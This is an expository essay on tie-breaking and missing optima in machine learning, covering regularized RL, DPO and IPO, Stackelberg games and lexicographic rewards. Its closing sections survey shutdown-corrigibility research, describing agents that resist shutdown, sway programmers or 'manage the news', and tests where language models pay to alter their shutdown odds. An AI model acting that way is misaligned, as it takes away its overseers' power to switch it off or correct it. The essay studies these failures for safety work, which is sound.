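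Suppose the reference policy takes the discouraged action 1 percent of the time, and anything the agent does after that action is optimal. After the alternative, the agent must make ten two-way choices correctly to earn the same reward, and the reference policy makes each one correctly with probability 1/2. The reference policy then follows a successful plan that starts with the discouraged action with probability 0.01, and one that starts with the alternative with probability 0.99/1,024, or about 0.001. Without discounting, the ordinary limit therefore takes the discouraged action 91 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent with decoupling.

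Decoupling also allows a proof that the policy converges as the temperature τ falls. Jhaveri and colleagues know of no general proof for the ordinary method when there are infinitely many states or actions. Under their assumptions, the ordinary method's values do converge, with an error of at most a constant times τ. But an error of 0.69τ is enough to double the odds between two actions. If the error kept moving between 0 and 0.69τ as τ fell, the odds would keep moving between 1 and 2. Decoupling makes the error small compared with τ, so the odds converge. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives the best actions at least some fixed probability in every state.

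Even the precision of the arithmetic can affect the outcome. Jhaveri and colleagues simulated a problem in which one optimal action leads to a fixed total reward and another leads to either double that amount or nothing. They ran the calculation with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, at temperatures down to 10⁻⁹. The ordinary method approached a different distribution of rewards at each precision, although both distributions had the optimal average. With decoupling, both runs came close to the distribution the theory predicts.

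In the two-step problem, for example, the values of the left and right states differ by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ when τ = 10⁻⁹. 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent a difference that small near 1, so a program using them would treat the values as equal and split evenly instead of 2 to 1.

### A best action that the reference policy never takes

Lowering the temperature doesn't always lead to an optimal policy. In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns 1 for naming exactly one half and 0 for any other number. The reference policy draws the number uniformly.

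Without a penalty, the agent should always name one half. But the reference policy names it with probability zero, so any policy that names it with positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the reference. At every positive temperature, the agent therefore does best by following the reference policy, which earns 0. The limit as the temperature goes to zero also earns 0, while the optimal value without the penalty is 1.

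The gap can't arise if there are finitely many actions and the reference policy takes each with positive probability, or if actions close to the best one are nearly as good. Otherwise, Jhaveri and colleagues argue, even the most advanced methods for continuous control can't do better than this limit, because policies that add random noise to their actions also have zero probability of choosing any exact number.

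### A loss that never reaches its minimum

Training also has to end somewhere when no best solution exists. The standard example is logistic regression, which learns to sort inputs into two classes. It gives an input x the score w · x, where w is a list of weights, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. If the correct class y is 1 or −1, the loss on that example is

log(1 + exp(−y w · x)).

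A dataset is linearly separable if some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights makes every loss smaller, and repeated doubling brings the total loss toward zero, but no finite weights reach zero.

Only the direction of w affects the predicted classes, and many directions bring the loss as close to zero as desired. Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both in the positive class. Weights in the direction (1, 1) or (3, 1) classify both examples correctly. But the new input (1, −2) scores −1 with weights (1, 1) and 1 with weights (3, 1), so the predicted class depends on which direction training selects.

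*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that on separable data, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the one with the largest margin. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The margin is the lowest score that any training example gets for its correct class, divided by the length of w. In the example, (1, 1) has a margin of 0.71 and (3, 1) has a margin of 0.32, so gradient descent approaches the direction of (1, 1) from any starting point.

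The loss on an example shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Late in training, almost all of the remaining loss comes from the examples with the lowest scores, so each step mainly raises those scores.

Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is typically proportional to 1/log t. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

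Suppose the weights in the example start at 5 and 0, training takes very small steps, and the loss is exp(−y w · x), which behaves the same way. After time t, the weights are log(e⁵ + t) and log(1 + t). The new input (10, −11) gets a positive score at t = 100, when the weights are 5.52 and 4.62, but a negative score at t = 1,000, when they are 7.05 and 6.91. The model classifies both training examples correctly at both times, and the loss is already 0.014 at t = 100. The prediction for the new input therefore depends on when training stops.

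Soudry and colleagues use the slow convergence to explain why continuing to train a classifier can help even after it has stopped making mistakes on the training data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that only some of the directions that fit the training data generalize well, and that a large margin guarantees good generalization in some settings.

A different algorithm can select a different direction. Suppose the only training example is (2, 1). Gradient descent approaches the direction (2, 1), while a method that always adjusts the single most useful weight changes only the first, which gives the direction (1, 0). These two directions classify the input (−1, 3) differently. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular method that adapts its step sizes, also changes which solution training selects. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*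 (2023) shows that gradient descent still approaches the maximum margin when it uses a large constant step size.

A shrinking penalty can select the same direction as gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues discuss earlier work that adds a penalty on the squared length of w, which gives the loss a finite minimizer. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the minimizer grows without limit, and its direction approaches the one with the largest margin. A fixed penalty generally leads to a different direction.

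The theory covers less for neural networks. *Position* (2026) reports that other researchers extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. In experiments on standard image datasets, the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

### Preferences that look certain

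Language models face a similar problem when developers train them on pairs of responses, one of which a person preferred. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response y to response y′ is

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

A reward difference of 1.39 corresponds to a preference of 80 percent, and a difference of 4.6 corresponds to 99 percent, but no finite difference corresponds to 100 percent.

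RLHF fits its reward model to these preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model by inverting the formula for the penalized optimum. Any policy π that gives every response a positive probability is the penalized optimum for the reward τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus any constant. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the recorded preferences.

If people always chose the same response from a pair, the loss keeps falling as the implied difference in reward grows, so no policy that gives both responses a positive probability minimizes it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward in the objective with the probability that a response is preferred.

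The following table shows how often the best policy gives the first of two responses if the reference policy gives each half the time.

| People prefer the first | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 72% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

With DPO, a strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference when one response is preferred 80 percent of the time, but has no effect on the optimum when it is preferred 100 percent of the time. With IPO, a strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference in both cases.

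Truly certain preferences may be rare, but preferences often look certain when a dataset has few judgments for each pair of responses. If 80 percent of people prefer the first response and the dataset contains one person's choice, the recorded preference is 100 percent for one response or the other. With three people, all three still agree slightly more than half the time. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that datasets often have only one or a few judgments for each pair.

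Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on three responses, a, b and c, with one judgment each for a over b, b over c and a over c. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated every setting ten times. DPO always ended up giving only response a, however strong the penalty. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. These were toy problems, so they show what the two losses lead to, but not how often the same problem occurs in large models.

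The problem goes away if every recorded preference is strictly between 0 and 100 percent and the Bradley–Terry model holds, because a finite optimal reward then exists (*Explicit Preference Optimization*, 2025). RLHF can also avoid infinite rewards when preferences look certain, because developers regularize the reward model or stop training it early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting makes RLHF more robust in practice, and that DPO loses this benefit by removing the reward model.

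### Probability that goes to untested responses

For many datasets, DPO has no best policy unless policies may give some responses a probability of zero, and then it has too many. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy flexible enough to set each response's probability separately. Any policy that gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every preferred response a positive one minimizes the loss. These include policies that rarely produce a preferred response and almost always produce text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

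For a fixed reference policy, the loss on each pair depends only on the ratio of the probabilities that the trained policy gives the two responses. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ has the same loss on that pair as one that gives them 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², even though the second policy puts almost all of its probability on other responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also point out that both responses can become less likely while their ratio improves.

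Where the probability goes depends on the model. Fisch and colleagues analyze a simple one that picks each word independently. Suppose its responses are two words long, its vocabulary is "no", "yes" and "thanks", and all three words start out equally likely. DPO trains it to prefer "no thanks" to "yes thanks". Each step raises the log weight of "no", lowers that of "yes" by the same amount, and leaves that of "thanks" at 0. When the log weights of "no" and "yes" reach 5 and −5, "no thanks" is 22,000 times as likely as "yes thanks". But the model produces "no thanks" only 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent before training. It produces "no no", a response nobody judged, 98.7 percent of the time.

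Real language models can shift probability in more harmful ways. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In another experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The researchers trace such shifts to pairs of responses whose internal representations are similar, and they measure this similarity to find the training examples that contribute most.

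*Rethinking DPO* (2025) also finds that training moves probability toward responses unlike those in the dataset. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that a limited policy can cause a different failure. In its example, the policy has three possible responses and a single adjustable parameter. Training makes the best response less likely and the second-best more likely. The outcome depends heavily on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

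### Restoring a finite optimum

IPO prevents infinite rewards by giving the loss a finite target. For each pair, it divides the odds of the preferred response under the new policy by its odds under the reference, and penalizes the squared difference between the logarithm of that ratio and 1/(2τ). With τ = 1, the target is 0.5, so two responses that started out equally likely end up at 62 and 38 percent.

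But IPO can still have many optimal policies if the data leave out some responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where people compare only the first two. The loss determines only the ratio of those two responses' probabilities. If the target is 0.5, probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 have the same loss as 0.0062, 0.0038 and 0.99. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that the optimum is unique if the comparisons cover every response that the reference policy can give and the new policy is limited to those responses. But a language model can write far more responses than any dataset contains.

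Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model. They train the policy so that its implied reward differences match the reward model's, which are always finite. If the training pairs cover all possible responses, the resulting policy is also optimal for the usual RLHF objective with that reward.

They also add a KL penalty with its arguments reversed, D(π_ref‖π). If a policy completely drops one of two equally likely responses, the usual divergence, D(π‖π_ref), is only 0.69 nats, but the reversed one is infinite. The reversed penalty also discourages shifting probability to untested text. If a policy keeps the relative probabilities of everything the reference would write but moves 99 percent of the total probability to other text, the penalty is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Past a certain point, a larger difference in reward barely lowers the DPO loss but keeps raising this penalty, so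 the combined objective has a finite optimum.

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods by training models to summarize posts. They used 30,000 pairs of summaries in which people seemed to prefer the longer one between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A reward model supplied the labels and also scored the results. The methods did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data, and significantly better on data with a misleading link between length and preference.

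Other researchers keep DPO and add a term to its loss. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes one variant that directly rewards high probability for preferred responses, and another that combines the KL penalty with a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. The first variant addresses the weakness in Fisch and colleagues' example, where a preferred response only needs a nonzero probability.

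### Equal scores and different behavior

Machine-learning researchers call a training problem underspecified if many models do equally well on the data but differ in ways that matter once people use them. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues made the term widely known in 2020. They trained models that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. The models did about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data, but some did clearly worse than others on inputs that differed from the training data. This is harder to detect than a failure of training, because the ordinary test results can't be used to tell which models will do worse.

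Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear model approaches the same direction from any starting point, so the selection is predictable. Training a large neural network might reach any of many solutions, and the seed, the order of the examples and the stopping time can all affect which one. More data of the same kind may not remove the differences. In the dataset with two training examples, further copies of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would leave both (1, 1) and (3, 1) free of errors, but a single labeled example at (1, −2) would rule one of them out.

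## Can designers control how ties are broken?

A designer offers an agent a bonus b, from 0 to 1, for taking a safe action. If the agent acts safely, it gets b and the designer gets 1 − b. Otherwise, both get 0. Since the agent maximizes its own payoff, any positive bonus makes it act safely. With no bonus, its two actions tie.

If the agent breaks this tie in the designer's favor, the best bonus is 0, and the designer gets 1. If the agent breaks it the other way, a bonus of 0 earns the designer nothing, a bonus of 0.1 earns 0.9, and a bonus of 0.01 earns 0.99. Halving any positive bonus earns the designer more, so no bonus reaches the supremum of 1. Whether the designer has a best bonus therefore depends on how the agent breaks a single tie, even though the agent has a best action for every bonus.

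If the agent tosses a coin at the tie, the designer still has no best bonus. Offering no bonus earns the designer 0.5 on average, less than a small positive bonus earns. The designer has a best bonus only if the agent is certain to act safely at the tie, or if there is a smallest possible payment. For example, if the safe action is worth a dollar and the designer pays in whole cents, the best bonus for an uncooperative agent is one cent.

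### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then chooses a best response. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) describes the two usual definitions of a solution. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and a weak one assumes that the follower breaks them against the leader.

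Favorable tie-breaking guarantees the leader a best strategy if the leader's strategies form a compact set, payoffs are continuous and the follower has finitely many actions. When a sequence of leader strategies converges, the follower chooses some action in response to infinitely many of them, and by continuity that action is still a best response at the limit. New ties can appear at the limit, but a favorable follower breaks them to help the leader, so the leader's value can't drop there and the extreme value theorem applies. An unfavorable follower breaks the new ties to hurt the leader, as happens at b = 0. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) extends this contrast to games in which the players take risk into account, where a strong equilibrium always exists but a weak one may not.

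The standard argument for assuming favorable ties is that the leader can usually secure them by giving up very little, as the designer does with a bonus of 0.01. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir for "generic" games, which form a dense set among all games. In these games, the leader can get within any ε > 0 of the payoff from favorable ties, however the follower breaks them.

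Suppose a guard protects site A with probability c and site B the rest of the time. A burglar who knows c gains 1 from robbing either site when it is unguarded. The owner loses 1 if the burglar robs A while it is unguarded and 10 if the burglar robs B while it is unguarded. At c = 0.5 the burglar is indifferent, so the owner's expected loss is 0.5 if the burglar chooses A and 5 if the burglar chooses B. At c = 0.49 the burglar strictly prefers A, and the owner's expected loss is 0.51.

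This method fails if the guard can only protect both sites together, and only half the time. The burglar is then indifferent between the sites under every schedule, so no small change to the schedule can make A the better choice. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* attributes another failure to flatness in the follower's utility. Such games are rare among all possible games, but designers can easily create one, for example by leaving the vases out of the robot's model of the building.

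A designer has to pay more to steer a follower that may settle for slightly less than its best payoff. If the agent in the opening example accepts any action within 0.1 of its best, it may still act unsafely for a bonus of exactly 0.1, so the designer has to pay more than 0.1 and again has no best bonus. If the agent accepts only losses strictly below 0.1, a bonus of exactly 0.1 is best. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) studies leaders who prepare for any near-best response. It gives a game in which the leader's strategy from the strong equilibrium earns at least 0.25 less than the best robust strategy. It also shows that when the leader has three actions, the payoff from a robust strategy can still depend on how the follower breaks ties.

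### Letting entropy break the tie

Bilevel reinforcement learning has the same structure. At the upper level, a designer chooses the reward function of an MDP. At the lower level, an agent learns an optimal policy for that reward. The designer's own objective depends on this policy, so if several policies are optimal, the objective has no definite value until something picks one. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a line of earlier work on incentive design assumed that the agent's optimal policy is unique.

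Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, instead pick the optimal policy with the greatest entropy, where each state's entropy is weighted by how often and how early the policy visits it. They prove that only one such policy exists. The proof is difficult because the average of two optimal policies need not be optimal, as with the two rooms and the prize, and because the weighted entropy isn't a concave function of the policy. They assume finitely many states and actions, a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability, and a well-behaved long-run distribution of states under every policy. As in the earlier results on shrinking penalties, the policy of an agent with an entropy bonus approaches this one as the bonus's weight τ falls to zero.

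In the opening example, this rule makes the agent toss a fair coin when b = 0. The designer's objective is then well defined for every b but still has no maximizer. It does have one when τ is fixed at a positive value. The agent then acts safely with probability 1/(1 + exp(−b/τ)), which is continuous in b, and the best bonus is as follows.

| τ | Best bonus | Chance of the safe action | Designer's payoff |
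|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 87.6% | 0.705 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 99.0% | 0.945 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 99.9% | 0.992 |

As τ shrinks, the best bonus approaches 0 and the designer's payoff approaches 1. But when both τ and the bonus are exactly 0, the payoff is 0.5. A designer who keeps lowering τ should therefore keep the bonus slightly above 0.

Zeng and colleagues do lower τ to zero during training, because a fixed τ solves a different problem from the one the designer posed. In tests on a gridworld (a simulated grid of squares) and on a small language model that learned to write happy tweets, a fixed τ generally led to worse solutions of the original problem. However, by their bounds, halving the error takes about 8 times as many samples when τ is fixed and about 1,000 times as many when it falls to zero.

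### An objective that matters only at ties

A designer can also give an agent a second objective for breaking ties. The agent then picks a policy that maximizes this tie-breaker among those that maximize its main objective. This is called a lexicographic objective, after the way dictionaries order words. Blackwell optimality refines average reward in a similar way.

The robot that loses 1 for every step it takes across a building could have a tie-breaker of −1 for every broken vase. Among the shortest routes, it would then take one that breaks the fewest vases. But it would still break a thousand vases to save a single step. If no policy maximizes the main objective, the tie-breaker never applies.

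In a finite MDP, the designer can get the same best policies from a single reward by adding the tie-breaker to the main objective with a small enough weight. For example, suppose every policy that isn't optimal for the main objective wastes at least one step, and at most ten vases can be broken. Then any positive weight below 0.1 works, because sparing all ten vases adds less to the reward than one wasted step takes away.

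But the right weight depends on the smallest difference in the main objective, which the designer may not know. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing a reward of 1 after 100 steps lowers the main objective by only 0.000027. If the robot could spare ten vases at the start by giving up that reward, the weight would have to be below 0.0000027 for the robot to keep the reward.

With infinitely many actions, there may be no weight on the tie-breaker small enough to reproduce the lexicographic objective. Suppose action 0 scores 1 on the main objective and 0 on the tie-breaker, while action n scores 1 − 2^(−n) on the main objective and 1 on the tie-breaker, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under the lexicographic objective, action 0 is the only best choice because it alone has the highest main score. If the tie-breaker is instead added with a weight of 0.01, action 7 beats action 0 with a total of about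 1.002, but no action is best because action n + 1 always scores higher than action n. The same happens with every positive weight.

A small weight also changes the ranking of policies that aren't optimal. For example, at a table with two equally long routes, one robot breaks the vase and wastes no steps, while another spares the vase but has a 1 percent chance of wasting a step. The lexicographic objective ranks the vase-breaker higher. A weight of 0.05 ranks it lower, because its penalty is 0.05 and the other robot's expected penalty is 0.01. Any positive weight reverses the lexicographic ranking if the chance of wasting a step is small enough. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, in general, no single reward function reproduces a lexicographic ranking of all policies.

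*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which preferences can't be expressed with a single reward and require a list of utilities in order of priority. Under its assumptions, an MDP with these utilities has a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary MDP. Such a policy isn't guaranteed to exist when the designer imposes a constraint instead.

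### Estimates that almost never tie

A learning agent has to estimate the values of its actions, and its estimates for two equally good actions will rarely match exactly. If two routes are both worth 1, the agent may estimate them at 1.0003 and 0.9998. It then takes the first route without using the tie-breaking rule.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) therefore give the agent a tolerance. In each state, the agent keeps every action whose estimated main value is within the tolerance of the highest, then uses the tie-breaker to choose among them. They prove that the agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is positive but smaller than the difference between any two actions' values. This must refer to actions whose values differ, since the difference between tied actions is zero.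 They call the condition "quite strong" because designers generally can't know the smallest difference in advance.

For larger tolerances, the proven guarantee is weaker and allows the losses at each step to add up, as they do for any agent that takes nearly best actions. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the trained agent loses at most 1 on the main objective.

This bound can be exact. Suppose an agent can enter a goal worth 1 or wait, and the tie-breaker rewards waiting. Waiting one step and then entering is worth 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the best, so the agent may wait. It faces the same choice at every step, so it waits forever and loses the whole prize. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents using two common rules of this kind, one with absolute slack and one with relative slack, can fail to reach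 the goal.

With a tolerance, the agent will give up as much of the main objective as the tolerance allows for even the slightest gain on the tie-breaker. If the main objective is safety and the tie-breaker is performance, one of the uses that Skalse and colleagues propose, the agent will accept less safety within the tolerance for slightly better performance. Their second method limits the total loss on the main objective instead of the loss in each state, and reduces the tolerance toward zero during training.

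Some designers want the agent to use the tolerance. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) trains an agent to do its task "reasonably well", then looks for the most robust policy among those that meet that standard. The designer chooses how much task reward the agent may give up for robustness.

### Making shutdown worth as much as staying on

Some proposals for keeping AI systems under control create ties on purpose. An agent that expects to achieve more by staying on has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and an agent that expects to achieve more by being switched off has a reason to provoke people into doing so. An agent that expects to achieve the same amount either way has neither reason.

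In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator who will destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could still seize the explosives or gain control of the person, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analyze a three-step version in which the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again.

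Let U_N be the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

Suppose an action leads to an expected normal utility of 10 if the button isn't pressed and an expected shutdown utility of 1 if it is. The correction adds 9 to the shutdown utility, so the agent expects 10 either way. The agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction doesn't depend on its last action. Soares and colleagues prove that it won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

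That result doesn't cover influence over the programmers that leaves the agent's normal utility unchanged. If the agent can talk them out of pressing the button in this way, doing so ties with leaving them alone, and the agent's tie-breaking rule determines whether they keep control.

Soares and colleagues describe two further gaps. First, the agent has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Second, suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machines and can make them stop when somebody presses the button. If this takes any extra effort, the agent won't do it, however much U_S penalizes machines that keep running, because the correction compensates it for that penalty in advance.

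The agent can also gain by "managing the news". In one example, a coin toss gives a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected normal utility given no press is then 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, behaving as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, and causes its own shutdown half the time.

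*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant, causal indifference, based on what would happen if something outside the agent's control fixed the state of the button. In the example, the coin would still have even odds, so the arm would add nothing. Under this variant the agent also has a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building machines that ignore the button, but no reason to keep the people who decide on shutdown properly informed. Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm at the time that gave an agent the right incentives in every plausible toy example.

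### Rewarding a random choice

Another proposal rewards the agent for behaving as if it were indifferent. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) want an agent to have preferences only between courses of action with the same time until shutdown. By their definition, an agent that always picks one option prefers it, and one that picks at random lacks a preference.

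Their reward function, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), has the agent play many rounds that it can't tell apart. In round i, a coin of value c earns the reward

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a round of that length. Repeating a length makes later rewards for that length smaller. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't tell which round it is in, so it does best by choosing the length at random.

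With two lengths, 64 rounds and λ = 0.9, an agent that collects everything available earns 18.8 in total if it always picks the same length, and 66.9 on average if it tosses a fair coin for the length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under the designer's reward chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible for each. Under utility indifference, by contrast, the agent is free to do anything at a tie.

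The latest version of the paper, from May 2026, tests this in nine small gridworlds. In the main one, a round lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 rounds each. They measured each agent's "usefulness", the expected share of the available coins it collects given the length it chose, and its "neutrality", the entropy of its choice of length, which is at most 1 bit here.

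| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The method needs an estimate of m, which may be hard to get outside a gridworld. In a test without the division by m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. That is a loose standard, since an agent that picks one length 89 percent of the time meets it.

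Usefulness does not measure what the agent loses by stopping early. Suppose a short round offers 1 coin and a long round offers 100. An ordinary agent collects 100 and a neutral one averages 50.5, but both have a usefulness of 1. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this loss has no limit, because the long round could offer any number of coins. Thorstad also argues that the main arguments for expecting agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe rest on unsupported assumptions, so designers may be accepting this loss for protection they don't need.

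### From coin tosses to accepting shutdown

An agent that chooses at random between short and long rounds might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that outside training the agent rarely picks a length directly and can only change the probabilities, usually by giving something up. Someone content to decide by tossing a coin has no reason to give anything up to bias the coin, so Thornley and colleagues expect a competent agent not to give anything up for a later shutdown.

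Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In the paper's first version, from April, a small Llama model could raise its expected reward by influencing its overseer. Models with ordinary training did so in 91 percent of 100 test prompts, and DReST models did so in 47 percent. Choosing randomly between the two options would give about 50 percent, so this result doesn't show that DReST models avoid influencing shutdown.

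A later version provides better evidence from two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 2,048 prompts with fixed lengths and tested on 500 prompts in which they can give up points to change the odds. In one test prompt, a speechwriting model has a 60 percent chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4 and a 40 percent chance of a late one with a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30 percent by giving up one point whether the shutdown is early or late. That raises its expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximizes the expected score should make this trade.

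| Model | Average probability of paying | Prompts where paying is the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before DReST | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 23% | 0% |

Both models' probability of giving up score to influence shutdown ended up well below one half, so DReST did more than make them choose at random. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent never makes this trade, and both models still made it with substantial probability. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports that Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length, which the theory doesn't require.

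The trained Qwen model was close to indifferent about changing the odds when it could do so without giving anything up. Thornley and colleagues' argument that neutral agents accept shutdown assumes that resisting always means giving something up. If an agent can delay its shutdown without such a loss, neutrality alone doesn't stop it.
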